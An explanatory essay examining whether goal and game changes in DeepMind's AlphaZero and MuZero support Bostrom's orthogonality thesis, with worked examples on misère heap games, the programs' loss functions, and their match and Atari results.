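# Changing the goal of AlphaZero and MuZero: what it shows about whether intelligence and goals are independent

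## The claim to be tested and the agents used to test it

AlphaZero and MuZero are computer programs that learn to play games by trial and error. The London laboratory DeepMind built both, and presented AlphaZero in 2017 and MuZero in 2019. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go well enough to beat a champion program in each. MuZero matched AlphaZero at those games and also learned 57 video games for the Atari 2600 console, scoring higher than a human tester in most of them. For each program, DeepMind used one learning algorithm and trained it separately on each game, with that game's way of winning or scoring.

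One algorithm has pursued checkmate, territory on a Go board and points in dozens of video games, and it became superhuman at nearly all of these games. Its competence does not seem to have determined its goals. One could infer that intelligence in general does not determine goals, and that a very capable machine could pursue almost any goal. Philosophers and AI-safety researchers call this conclusion the orthogonality thesis. If it is true, nobody can assume that a machine will be benign merely because it is intelligent.

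### What the thesis claims

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's deliberately odd examples are counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating digits of pi for ever, and making as many paperclips as possible.

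Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, which is skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to achieve ends. An agent can be very good at all this and still want something pointless. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man with ordinary feelings about pleasure and pain, except that he does not care about any that will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit argued that such a preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on this, but points out that the man could still plan flawlessly. He argues that a search for the best plan can serve any goal. AlphaZero is an obvious place to look for evidence because it contains such a search.

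Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He adds in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility and does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent machine a chosen goal.

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, defended a narrower claim in *General Purpose Intelligence* (Armstrong, 2013). He concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, since some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence and others are so complex that checking them would cripple the agent. He argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. "Can exist" could mean that such agents are possible in theory or that people could build them. Armstrong does not claim to have proved the thesis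 for agents that people could build, and defends only the weaker claim that high intelligence constrains their final goals very little.

Armstrong argues in part that anyone who thinks no efficient agent could have a certain goal must also think that no pattern of reinforcement learning could train one to pursue it. Reinforcement learning is training by reward, and AlphaZero and MuZero both learn this way. Successfully training either program to pursue a goal is therefore direct evidence that an efficient agent can have that goal, to the extent that a game-playing program counts as intelligent. Armstrong's definition of artificial intelligence requires an ability to achieve goals "in varied and general situations", and a program that plays only chess falls well short of it.

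A third formulation comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. In the weak form, for every tractable goal (roughly, one that someone could work out how to achieve), there is a possible agent that pursues it. In the strong form, that agent need be no more complicated or inefficient than the goal itself requires. He asks the reader to imagine aliens who pay a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make paperclips for the money, and on the strong form an agent that simply wanted paperclips could do at least as well. The strong form would be false if such an agent needed a mental blind spot to keep it from seeing that paperclips are pointless, and the blind spot made it less capable.

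The thesis is only that some design exists for each goal, and neither form requires every design to suit every goal. Yudkowsky's own example of a design that does not is AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent whose goal can only be a function of its sensory input, such as a reward signal. It would be hard to rework it to pursue the creation of diamonds in the outside world. The thesis is hard to refute with a game-playing program, because if AlphaZero fails to learn an objective, another design might still succeed. AlphaZero's successes go a little beyond what the weak form needs, since a single design served several objectives.

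### Four readings

People use the thesis to make at least four different claims.

| Reading | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | For each goal, some highly intelligent agent that pursues it could exist | A goal that no intelligent agent of any design could have |
| No extra cost | Building that agent is no harder than the goal itself makes it | A goal that is easy to plan for but hard to build an agent around |
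| Statistical independence | Among agents that people actually build, intelligence is unrelated to goals | A correlation between capability and goals across real systems |
| Exchange | One agent can drop its goal for another while running and keep its abilities | An agent whose skill collapses when its goal changes |

Bostrom and Armstrong argue mainly that intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any goal, and Yudkowsky's strong form claims that combining them adds no extra difficulty. Much of the reason people read the thesis as a claim of independence is its name. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that many people understand "orthogonal" as "uncorrelated", and that loose wording in both Bostrom's and Armstrong's papers encourages this. In an informal poll reported in the post, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply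 little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The polls are weak evidence of how common the confusion is, because the samples are tiny and a comment posted under the second poll may have swayed the answers.

The two claims are distinct. Even if an agent could exist, people might rarely build it, because most developers would rather build something that people can live with. Armstrong made a similar point in an earlier draft of *General purpose intelligence*. He expected the thesis to narrow as real designs became known. By the eve of the first AIs, he thought, the likely outcome would be a machine with particular goals, either the ones its designers wanted or some specific error. The published paper omits that section. Experiments with games show little about which goals are likely,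 because the researchers picked the objectives and the programs had no opportunity to end up with different ones.

Armstrong is cautious about exchange. He declines to argue that intelligence and goals vary freely "in any dynamical sense", but he also finds it implausible that an agent would lose its general ability to predict and plan as soon as its goals changed, a view close to the exchange reading. Whether an exchange would work depends largely on the agent's internal design. If the agent has a separate utility function, a formula that scores outcomes, a programmer can substitute another formula. A neural network may have no such detachable part. According to *Orthogonality is expensive*, an online essay, a policy learned for one reward may be very bad under another, while agents that keep the planner separate from the reward are more flexible but need far more computation, since they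 must plan in full at every step. AlphaZero combines a planner with a learned network, and one cannot tell from its general outline how well it would survive an exchange.

### How the two programs learn

AlphaZero uses a neural network that takes a board position and returns a policy, which gives a probability for each possible move, and a value, which estimates the expected outcome of the game. To choose a move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a form of lookahead that explores lines of play and averages the evaluations found at their ends. The search favours moves that the policy rates as likely, that have led to high values and that it has not yet explored much. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started from a random network and let the program play both sides of every game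 (self-play). At the end of each game, the rules determine a win, a draw or a loss. Training then shifts the network's values towards the actual results and its policy towards the moves that the search favoured. The search usually finds better moves than the network would pick alone, so the network improves by copying it, and the improved network then guides a better search. The program sees no human games, but it is given the rules, which the search uses to work out where each move leads, when the game is over and who has won.

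*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which learns its own model of each game instead of being given the rules. One part of the model turns what the program observes, such as a Go board or an Atari screen, into an internal state. Another part takes that state and a candidate move, and predicts the next internal state and the immediate reward. A third part predicts a policy and a value from the internal state, and the tree search runs inside this learned model. The internal state need not resemble the real board, because the model is trained only to predict reward, policy and value accurately. MuZero also handles single-player games and points that arrive during play, as Atari requires. Without the rules, it must learn the dynamics of a game, meaning what each move leads to apart from who wins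 or what scores. The objective still comes from outside, as a number. In board games this is the final result, which the designers treat as a reward on the last move.

The name "AlphaZero" can refer either to the algorithm or to a network it has trained, and the two are easy to confuse when drawing conclusions about goals from results in games. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, using the same settings except for the amount of random exploration, which they scaled to the number of legal moves. The three resulting networks are not interchangeable. Aske Plaat notes in the textbook *Learning to Play* (2020) that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. Because no trained network was switched from chess to Go, these results don't show whether an agent can exchange one goal for another.

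### Three things called a goal

A game-playing program has a "goal" in at least three senses. The first is the win condition in the rules, such as checkmate, which is part of the game whether or not a program plays it. The second is the reward used in training, a number whose expected total the program learns to increase. People have to design this reward, and it can depart from the rules. The rules of chess, for example, don't set how much a draw is worth compared with a win. Silver and colleagues scored a loss as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1. They also stopped chess and shogi games that exceeded a maximum length and scored them as draws, even if one player was slowly winning.

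The goal that the trained program pursues when it plays is a separate question, because nobody writes that goal down. Training adjusts the network's parameters, and an observer has to infer the goal from the program's behaviour or inner workings. Armstrong suggests an informal test, under which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. AlphaZero passes this test within chess. Silver and colleagues started matches from each of twelve popular human openings, and AlphaZero came out ahead of Stockfish, then the champion chess program, from all of them. But the test can't reliably distinguish between similar goals. A program that aimed at checkmate and a program that aimed at positions its own network rates highly would play almost identically wherever the ratings were accurate, and would differ only in positions where the network is wrong.

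"Objective" is a safer word than "goal" for whatever training rewards, such as a win condition or a score, because it leaves open whether the trained program has that goal itself. A goal swap replaces one objective with another and keeps as much else as possible the same. Researchers can do this before training, by giving the new objective to an untrained network, or after training, by giving it to a network that has already learned a different one.

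### Questions to put to each experiment

How much a goal swap supports the thesis depends first on what the experimenters changed. Going from chess to Go changes the win condition, the board, the pieces and the legal moves. Silver and colleagues gave the chess network 119 layers of board data and 4,672 encoded moves to choose from, while the Go network had 17 layers and 362 moves. When this much changes at once, success shows that the algorithm can learn different games, but it is much less clear what it shows about pursuing different goals in the same world. A cleaner experiment would keep the board and the moves the same and change only the win condition.

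What stayed fixed matters just as much, because "the same intelligence" could mean the same algorithm, the same settings or the same trained network. Changing the goal before training preserves at most the algorithm and its settings. This can support the claim that a capable agent could have had another goal, but it cannot show that a capable agent would keep its skill if someone changed its goal.

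Success is also harder to measure when the objective is new. In chess and shogi, AlphaZero played engines that experts had refined for many years, so beating them was evidence of strong play. For Atari, researchers use a human-normalised score, on which random play is 0% and the human tester is 100%. If nobody has pursued an objective before, there are no strong opponents or practised humans to compare the agent with, and "superhuman" may be a very low standard.

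Finally, the objectives all come from games. People designed chess, shogi, Go and the Atari games for other people to learn and enjoy, and each gives a result that a computer can determine exactly. In *AlphaZero*, a general account of the program, DeepMind suggests that the method could master "potentially any perfect information game", meaning a game in which nothing is hidden from either player. It also concedes that AI systems often fail at even slightly modified tasks. The thesis is meant to cover far more than games like these, including the goals of Bostrom's sand-counter and paperclip-maker, which have little in common with beating an opponent or raising a score on a screen.

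## Where the objective sits in AlphaZero and MuZero, and how it is changed

A programmer can change AlphaZero's objective within the same game by editing very little code. AlphaZero receives its objective as a number that the rules assign to a finished game, and its search and learning code works the same way whatever earns that number. MuZero also receives its objective as a number during training, but once trained, it plans without using the rules, and its objective is stored only in its network's parameters.

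### One training cycle in AlphaZero

Consider a single move in one of AlphaZero's self-play games. With its adjustable parameters written as θ, the network turns the position s into a policy p and a value v:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

The value estimates the final result for the player to move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

The search then runs 800 simulations. Each one starts at the current position and follows moves already in the search tree until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. At each step it takes the move with the highest score. In a copy of the pseudocode that the GitHub user erenon posted as *Pseudo code of Alpha Zero* (2018), the score is approximately

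score = Q + 1.25 × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value that earlier simulations found after the move, P is the probability the policy gives the move, N is the number of visits to the current position, and n is the number of visits to the move. Suppose a position has had 100 visits. One move has 60 of them, a probability of 0.5 and an average value of 0.40, so it scores about 0.50. Another has only 4 visits, a probability of 0.1 and an average value of 0.30, but it scores 0.55. The search tries the second move next, even though its average value so far is lower.

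When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search passes the value back along the line of moves, updating the average for each move. A position that is good for one player is equally bad for the other, so the search converts the value each time it passes from one player to the other. The code in erenon's copy measures values from 0 to 1 and gives the opponent 1 minus the value. *alpha zero*, an online explanation of the search, describes flipping the sign at each step on a scale from −1 to +1.

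After the last simulation, each move's share of the visits becomes its probability in a new distribution, π. AlphaZero picks its move at random according to π, at least early in the game. In erenon's copy, it does this for the first 30 moves and then always plays the most visited move.

The game goes on like this until the rules end it or it reaches the length limit. The rules then score the result as z = −1, 0 or +1. Each position goes into the training data with its π and with z as seen by the player whose turn it was. Training adjusts θ to reduce a quantity called the loss:

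l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. If the network gave a position the value 0.2 and the player went on to win (z = 1), this term is 0.64 and training pushes the value up. If the win condition were inverted, the same game would have z = −1, the term would be 1.44, and training would push the value down. The middle term is smallest when the policy p matches the search's probabilities π. The last term keeps the parameters small, with a strength set by the constant c.

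Only z in this formula depends directly on the win condition. The policy target π depends on it indirectly, because the search visits high-value moves more often.

The win condition also enters during the search. When a simulation reaches the end of the game, AlphaZero stops it there and uses the result under the rules instead of the network's value, as Schrittwieser and colleagues explain. The simplified copy on GitHub omits this step.

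A goal swap has to change both the training target z and the way the search scores finished games. Suppose players take stones from a heap, and taking the last stone used to win but now loses. If a programmer changed only z, a search with three stones left would still count taking all three as a win. It would visit that move often, and the policy would learn to play it, while the value learned that such games end in defeat. Using one function to score finished games for both purposes would avoid this conflict. In erenon's copy, "terminal_value" could serve this purpose, since it already supplies the training target for both players. Its body is blank except for a comment that the value depends on the game. To train AlphaZero on the misère variant of a game, which is the same game with the win condition inverted, a programmer could reverse the sign of what this function returns and leave the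 rest of the code alone.

### What form the objective can take

The objective has to assign a number to each outcome, and the choice of numbers sometimes matters. AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor that played only Go, estimated the probability of winning, which is enough when every game ends in a win or a loss. AlphaZero estimates the expected result instead, to account for draws. With only two outcomes, any numbers that rank a win above a loss make the same moves best, but with three, the spacing between the numbers also matters. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss is worth −1, and a player can choose between a certain draw and an even chance of winning or losing. The player should be indifferent if a draw is worth 0, take the draw if it is worth 0.5, and gamble if it is worth −0.5. These are three different objectives, although they all rank a win above a draw and a draw above a loss.

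Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric*, address a burden on the user. Someone who wants AlphaZero to win, and also to win by a large margin, must decide how many points of margin are worth a given risk of losing. They modified the algorithm so that it needs only a ranking of the possible outcomes from best to worst, which someone outside the program still has to provide.

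An objective can also depend on facts that the network does not receive. In chess, a game is drawn after a position occurs three times or after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. The board alone doesn't show how close either draw is, so Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero's network counters for both. MuZero's designers instead extended its chess input to the last 100 board positions so that it could predict draws correctly. If the objective were changed so that whoever made the first capture won, AlphaZero's chess input would be inadequate. It covers only the last eight positions, so it wouldn't reliably show who made a capture 40 moves earlier. A programmer would have to change the input as well as the scoring function, and would then no longer be changing only the objective.

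### How the objective enters MuZero

Schrittwieser and colleagues write the three parts of MuZero's learned model as a representation function h, a dynamics function g and a prediction function f:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

Here o₁ to oₜ are the observations so far, s is an internal state, a is a candidate move, r is the predicted reward, and k is the number of moves the model has looked ahead. To look three moves ahead, MuZero applies h once and g three times, then evaluates the result with f.

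To train these functions, MuZero takes a position from a recorded game and feeds g the next five moves that it actually made. At the starting position and after each of the five moves, it compares its predictions with what happened:

l = Σ [ lʳ(u, r) + lᵛ(z, v) + lᵖ(π, p) ] + c‖θ‖²

The three terms in brackets are losses for reward, value and policy, and each measures the gap between a target and a prediction. The reward target u is the reward that the game really gave. The policy target π comes from the search, as in AlphaZero. The value target z is more complicated, because an Atari game can last half an hour and give points throughout. MuZero uses an n-step return, which adds up the rewards of the next n steps and then adds the search's own estimate, ν, of everything after that:

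z = u₁ + γu₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₙ + γⁿν

In Atari, the discount γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count a little less. With n = 3 and γ = 0.997, rewards of 0, 10 and 0 followed by an estimate of 50 give a target of about 59.5. MuZero uses n = 10 for Atari. In board games, the sum runs to the end of the game without a discount, so z is the final result.

The score of an Atari game therefore enters MuZero's training twice, as the reward target u and as part of the value target z. Board games give no reward before the end, and Schrittwieser and colleagues leave out the reward loss for them, so the win condition enters only through the value target. In these games MuZero learns values that combine the win condition with what each move leads to and how well both sides play, and it never learns the win condition separately.

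Atari scores also differ in scale from game to game. If Q ran into the thousands, it would outweigh the part of the search score that encourages exploration. MuZero prevents this by rescaling values using the lowest and highest it has found in the current search tree, so this step needs no adjustment for a new scoring system. Dividing by the highest possible score would also work, but someone would have to look up that score for each game.

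When MuZero plans, it does not treat the end of the game specially. It uses the network's value there as it does everywhere else, and a simulation can continue past the end, where the network has been trained to keep predicting the same value. The real game still supplies the list of legal moves at the current position, but it gives the search no information about who wins. A programmer therefore cannot change the objective of a trained board-game MuZero by editing the rules.

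| | AlphaZero | MuZero, board games | MuZero, Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target for the value | Final result | Final result | Rewards over ten steps, plus an estimate of the rest |
| Target for the reward | None | None | Reward at each step |
| Result used when a simulation reaches the end | Supplied by the rules | Predicted by the network | Predicted by the network |
| What a programmer could edit after training | The result supplied by the rules | Nothing separate from the network | The predicted reward, before the search uses it |

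The options in the last row have limited effect. Changing the win condition in a trained AlphaZero's search affects only the simulations that reach the end of a game. The rest stop at positions that the network still evaluates according to the old objective. Overwriting MuZero's predicted reward in Atari has a similar limitation, because the network's value still estimates the old score beyond the last simulated step.

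### A worked example with a heap of stones

A small game makes it possible to calculate exactly what a swap changes. Two players take turns to remove one, two or three stones from a heap, and whoever takes the last stone wins. Ferguson, in *Game Theory*, a set of lecture notes, solves this game by working backwards from the end. Write V(n) for the value of a heap of n stones to the player about to move, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If no stones are left, the opponent has just taken the last one, so V(0) = −1. For every larger heap, the player chooses the move that leaves the opponent worst off:

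V(n) = the largest of −V(n − 1), −V(n − 2) and −V(n − 3)

The formula leaves out any move that would take more stones than there are. With one, two or three stones left, the player to move takes them all and wins. With four, every move leaves the opponent one, two or three stones, so the player loses. With five, six or seven, the player can leave four and win. The pattern repeats, so the player to move loses whenever the number of stones is a multiple of 4.

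In the misère variant, whoever takes the last stone loses. Ferguson notes that only the label of the final position changes in such a variant, and he leaves this one as an exercise. The calculation now starts from V(0) = +1, because when a player faces an empty heap, the opponent has just taken the last stone and lost. The formula for larger heaps stays the same. A single stone is a loss, since the player has to take it. Two, three and four stones are wins, because the player can leave one. Heaps of 5, 9, 13 and every fourth number after that are also losses.

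| Stones | Value if the last stone wins | Winning move | Value if the last stone loses | Winning move | First value with its sign flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | – | +1 | – | +1 |
| 1 | +1 | take 1 | −1 | – | −1 |
| 2 | +1 | take 2 | +1 | take 1 | −1 (wrong) |
| 3 | +1 | take 3 | +1 | take 2 | −1 (wrong) |
| 4 | −1 | – | +1 | take 3 | +1 |
| 5 | +1 | take 1 | −1 | – | −1 |
| 6 | +1 | take 2 | +1 | take 1 | −1 (wrong) |
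| 7 | +1 | take 3 | +1 | take 2 | −1 (wrong) |
| 8 | −1 | – | +1 | take 3 | +1 |
| 9 | +1 | take 1 | −1 | – | −1 |

The same procedure produces both sets of values, which differ only because of a single number at the start. The procedure does not favour either objective. In this small case, the ability to plan is independent of the goal, much as Bostrom describes.

The procedure's results depend heavily on the goal. Both rules allow a winning move when the heap has 2, 3, 6 or 7 stones, and so on. At each of these sizes, each rule has only one winning move, and the two moves differ. A player who had memorised the moves for one rule would therefore always choose wrongly under the other at these sizes. Ferguson's game starts with 21 stones, and the first player wins by taking one, but under the misère rule 21 stones is a lost position for the first player.

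Flipping the signs of the old values gives the wrong value at half of all heap sizes, as the last column of the table shows. With two stones, for example, the flipped value is −1, a loss, but the player can win by taking one stone and forcing the opponent to take the other.

Flipping the sign of the old values fails because they describe play in which both players try to take the last stone. With two stones left, such a player takes both. The flipped value correctly scores that move as a loss under the misère rule, but a player who knew the new rule would not make it. The flipped values are therefore wrong wherever the player to move can win whichever rule applies.

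AlphaZero could run into the same problem if someone changed the win condition partway through training. The code in erenon's copy keeps the last million games and recomputes z whenever it samples a position from them. If the rule changed so that taking the last stone lost the game instead of winning it, the stored games would immediately get new scores, but their moves would still come from players trying to take the last stone. The network would at first learn values much like the flipped ones, along with the old policy. It could learn the correct values only as new games replaced the old ones.

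### How much play changes depends on the game

Nim is a similar game with several heaps, in which a player removes any number of stones from one heap. Ferguson describes the mathematician Charles Bouton's method for playing its misère variant. The player makes the same moves as in ordinary Nim while at least two heaps contain more than one stone. When only one such heap is left, the player reduces it to one stone or none, whichever leaves an odd number of one-stone heaps, where ordinary Nim calls for an even number. For example, from heaps of 1, 1 and 5, the winning move in ordinary Nim removes the whole heap of 5, and the winning move in misère Nim leaves one stone of it.

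Ordinary and misère Nim have exactly opposite objectives but nearly identical winning play, so an expert at ordinary Nim needs to learn very little to master the misère variant. An expert at the single-heap game has to relearn every winning move. But flipping the signs works even worse in Nim, because the same player wins under both rules in every position that has a heap of two or more stones, and the flipped value is wrong in all of them.

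Nim's simplicity misled people about other games, which usually need more than a trivial adjustment. In *Advances in losing* (Plambeck, 2009), a survey of misère games, the mathematician Richard Guy recalls that he and several other writers assumed such an adjustment would always be enough. Dawson's Chess, a game played with rows of pawns, was originally a misère game. In 1956 mathematicians published a complete analysis of the version in which the last player to move wins, but more than fifty years later nobody had completed one for the misère version. In Pascal's Beans, which Plambeck introduces, players slide beans up a triangular board. When the last player to move wins, four values and a simple rule for adding them are enough to analyse any position, but the misère version needs a system of twelve elements.

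These cases bear on the claim that combining intelligence with a different goal adds no extra difficulty. Plambeck points out that the backward calculation follows the same rule in misère play as in normal play, except at the final position. A computer that worked through every position would therefore do the same amount of work for either objective. The extra difficulty in misère play lies in finding a compact description that covers positions of any size. AlphaZero's network also has to represent a huge number of positions compactly, so one objective could be harder to learn than its opposite even though the code differs by a single sign. The mathematics does not settle whether this happens, because a network learns approximate values for a board of fixed size and does not need a complete theory. Even if it did happen, the strong form of the orthogonality thesis could still be true, since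 it allows for any difficulty that comes from the goal itself.

### A swap in self-play changes both players

AlphaZero uses one network to play both sides and one scoring function to set the targets for both, so a programmer who inverts the win condition also changes the opponent's objective. In misère chess, where the checkmated player wins, AlphaZero would have to force its opponent to checkmate it while the opponent tried hard to avoid doing so. This is very different from trying to lose an ordinary game, in which the opponent is trying to deliver checkmate.

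The heap of stones shows how large the difference is. Whether the player to move can get the opponent to take the last stone depends on what both players are trying to do.

| Who tries to avoid the last stone | Heap sizes at which the opponent ends up taking it |
|---|---|
| Neither player | 4, 8, 12 and so on |
| Only the player to move | Every size except 1 |
| Both players | Every size except 1, 5, 9 and so on |

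The first row corresponds to flipping the signs of the old values, the middle row is what people usually mean by losing on purpose, and the last row is the misère game. With five stones, a player who wants to lose can take two, and an opponent who wants the last stone will take the remaining three. If the opponent also wants to avoid the last stone, the same move fails, because the opponent takes two and leaves one, which the first player must take.

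AlphaZero's search could not handle the middle row without further changes, because the two players there want the same result. The search treats whatever is good for one player as equally bad for the other, so it reverses each value as it passes from player to player. A programmer would have to remove that reversal and also keep track of which player has which goal. The easy swap changes only how the rules score a finished game. The players' goals remain opposed, but each player now seeks the result it previously tried to avoid.

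If AlphaZero learns a misère variant by self-play, it practises only against an opponent with the same new objective. Strong results would therefore show that two players with the same unusual goal can become skilled at competing for it. They would not directly show how well one such player would do against opponents who kept the ordinary goal. In Atari games, MuZero plays alone, so a new score changes its objective but not the code that controls the enemies on the screen.

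## Changing the whole game: chess, shogi, Go and 57 Atari games

DeepMind's main results come from experiments that changed the whole game before training, and not only the objective.

### AlphaZero's matches

Silver and colleagues trained each AlphaZero network for 700,000 steps, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the self-play games. In chess, AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours and overtook Stockfish after four. In shogi, it overtook Elmo, the 2017 champion program, in less than two hours.

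DeepMind then ran two sets of matches. In the first, in 2017, AlphaZero played 100 games against each opponent with one minute per move. A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported longer matches in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, with three hours per player for each game plus 15 seconds per move. The opponent in Go was a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

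| Game | Opponent | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | Won 91.2% of games |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | 60 wins, 40 losses | Won 61% of games |

The first chess match started a dispute. Doggers, in *AlphaZero Chess*, reported the score as 64–36, counting each draw as half a point, and asked Stockfish's developers for their reaction. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, replied that the result was "not particularly meaningful", in a comment that the forum user Pineta reposted in *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*. Romstad pointed out that Stockfish's code for choosing when to spend extra time on a position is useless when every move gets exactly one minute. He added that DeepMind had used a year-old version and run it with far more parallel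 search threads than anyone had properly tested. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) carried a similar complaint about the time limit. The chess website chess24 reported that critics also thought Stockfish had too little memory for storing positions it had already analysed.

The 2018 match met most of these objections. Stockfish could manage its own time, and it ran on 44 processor cores, as it had when it won the computer championship. AlphaZero also beat the newest development version of Stockfish and a version with a strong book of opening moves. It still won when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. The hardware was still unequal, because Stockfish cannot use the chips that AlphaZero runs on, and the two kinds of hardware cannot be compared exactly.

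The dispute matters for the claim that AlphaZero was the best chess program in the world, but hardly affects the argument about goals. Computers had played chess better than any human for two decades, so AlphaZero would have been superhuman even if it had narrowly lost to Stockfish. Similarly, the version of AlphaGo Zero in these matches had trained for three days, and DeepMind later trained AlphaGo Zero for more than four times as long. But even the three-day version was stronger than the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

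### MuZero's scores

Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and was slightly stronger in Go, although it used a somewhat smaller network.

For Atari, they averaged MuZero's score over 1,000 plays of each game and converted it to the human-normalised scale:

normalised score = (MuZero − random play) / (human tester − random play)

In Breakout, for example, random play scored 1.72 points, the human tester scored 30.47 and MuZero scored 864. This gives MuZero a normalised score of 2,999%. Across the 57 games, MuZero's median normalised score was 2,041% and its mean was 4,999%. The best earlier program, R2D2, had a median of 1,921% and a mean of 4,025%. MuZero beat the human tester in 51 games and fell far short in the other six.

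The percentages are a poor way to compare MuZero's skill across games. In Pong it scored the maximum of 21 points, but this is only 118% because the human tester averaged 14.59. In Time Pilot, where points can keep accumulating, it reached 28,487%. Time Pilot, Assault and Krull together account for more than a quarter of the mean. The count of 51 games is a better measure of how many objectives the algorithm can learn to pursue well, because a few enormous scores cannot inflate it.

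### Several things changed at once

Moving from Go to chess changes the win condition from territory to checkmate, but it also changes almost everything else. A Go stone stays where the player puts it unless the opponent captures it, and the same local rules apply all over the board. Chess pieces move, a queen can cross the board in one turn, and pawns only go forward. Silver and colleagues thought these features made chess less suited than Go to their type of network. If AlphaZero had failed at chess, nobody could have said whether the new objective or the new rules of movement were the cause.

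AlphaZero learned to pursue territory in Go and checkmate in chess. But these experiments never tested it on two objectives under the same rules, so they cannot show how much its skill depends on the objective.

Chess and shogi are closer to each other than to Go, but they have nearly the same objective, which is to checkmate the opponent's king. They differ mainly in their dynamics, since shogi has a larger board and players can put captured pieces back on it as their own. Going from chess to shogi is therefore almost the opposite of a goal swap, and the three board games have only about two distinct win conditions.

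The Atari games have more in common with one another than chess has with Go. MuZero receives screen images in the same format from every game and encodes its actions using a common list of 18. But each game still has its own scoring system and dynamics, so the comparison has the same problem.

None of these experiments transferred a trained network to another game either. A chess network would have to be altered just to accept a Go position as input.

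### What people changed from game to game

People designed a different input and output for each of AlphaZero's board games and changed several settings. *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025), a review of DeepMind's work, therefore exaggerates slightly when it describes AlphaZero as learning different games "without requiring game-specific adjustments".

| AlphaZero setting | Chess | Shogi | Go |
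|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of input | 119 | 362 | 17 |
| Moves the network can choose from | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |
| Exploration noise | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Result of a game that runs too long | Draw | Draw | Scored from the final board |

AlphaZero adds exploration noise, a random adjustment to the policy, at the start of each search so that it sometimes tries moves the network rates poorly. The number in the table controls how evenly the noise spreads over the moves. It is smallest for Go, which has the most legal moves, so the noise there falls on a small share of them. In the 2018 version, Silver and colleagues also varied how the size of the training adjustments changed over time. *Learning to Play* describes this difference as slight and confined to Go.

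These adjustments probably contributed little to AlphaZero's skill. When Silver and colleagues replaced the grid of chess and shogi moves with a plain list, AlphaZero trained a little more slowly but reached almost the same strength. They report that many other reasonable encodings also worked.

MuZero used one group of settings for the board games and another for Atari, and the differences between them are larger.

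| MuZero setting | Board games | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations per search | 800 | 50 |
| Discount | 1 (none) | 0.997 |
| Loss for the value | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
| Scale of the value | Unchanged | Compressed |
| Input | Last 8 boards (100 in chess) | Last 32 screens and actions |
| Positions used for training | Chosen evenly | Chosen more often where the value was badly wrong |

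Some of these settings only make learning easier. Atari scores range from a few points to more than a million, so the network predicts a compressed version of each value x:

h(x) = sign(x) × (√(|x| + 1) − 1 + 0.001x)

For negative values, the last term uses the absolute value of x. The formula turns 100 into about 9 and 10,000 into about 109. MuZero converts the network's predictions back to ordinary points before the search uses them. Schrittwieser and colleagues chose cross-entropy, a loss that treats the prediction as a set of probabilities, because it was more stable than squared error when scores varied this much.

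The discount is different, because it changes the objective itself. With a discount of 0.997, a point earned 231 steps from now is worth half as much as one earned immediately. MuZero chooses an action once every four frames, so 231 steps is about 15 seconds of play. The published scores count early and late points equally. So in Atari, MuZero trained on a slightly different objective from the one DeepMind used to judge it, and people had to choose how the two differed.

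### How much structure people built in

DeepMind described AlphaZero as learning *tabula rasa*, or from a blank slate. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that it doesn't. He divides the sources of a system's abilities into built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing a problem, built-in knowledge and experience. A blank slate would have a minimal learning algorithm and get everything else from experience. AlphaZero's programmers gave it tree search, the rules, the layout of the board and convolutional layers, a network design that can recognise the same pattern anywhere on the board.

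Marcus compares AlphaZero with DeepMind's 2015 Atari program, which had no tree search, was not given the rules, and learned from the screen and the score. He suspects that the Atari program would have failed at Go. If so, part of AlphaZero's strength comes from its built-in search and rules. He offers no test of this, but *Learning to Play* shows that search matters. It reports that AlphaGo Zero was about 2,000 rating points weaker without search, a gap at which the stronger player would win virtually every game.

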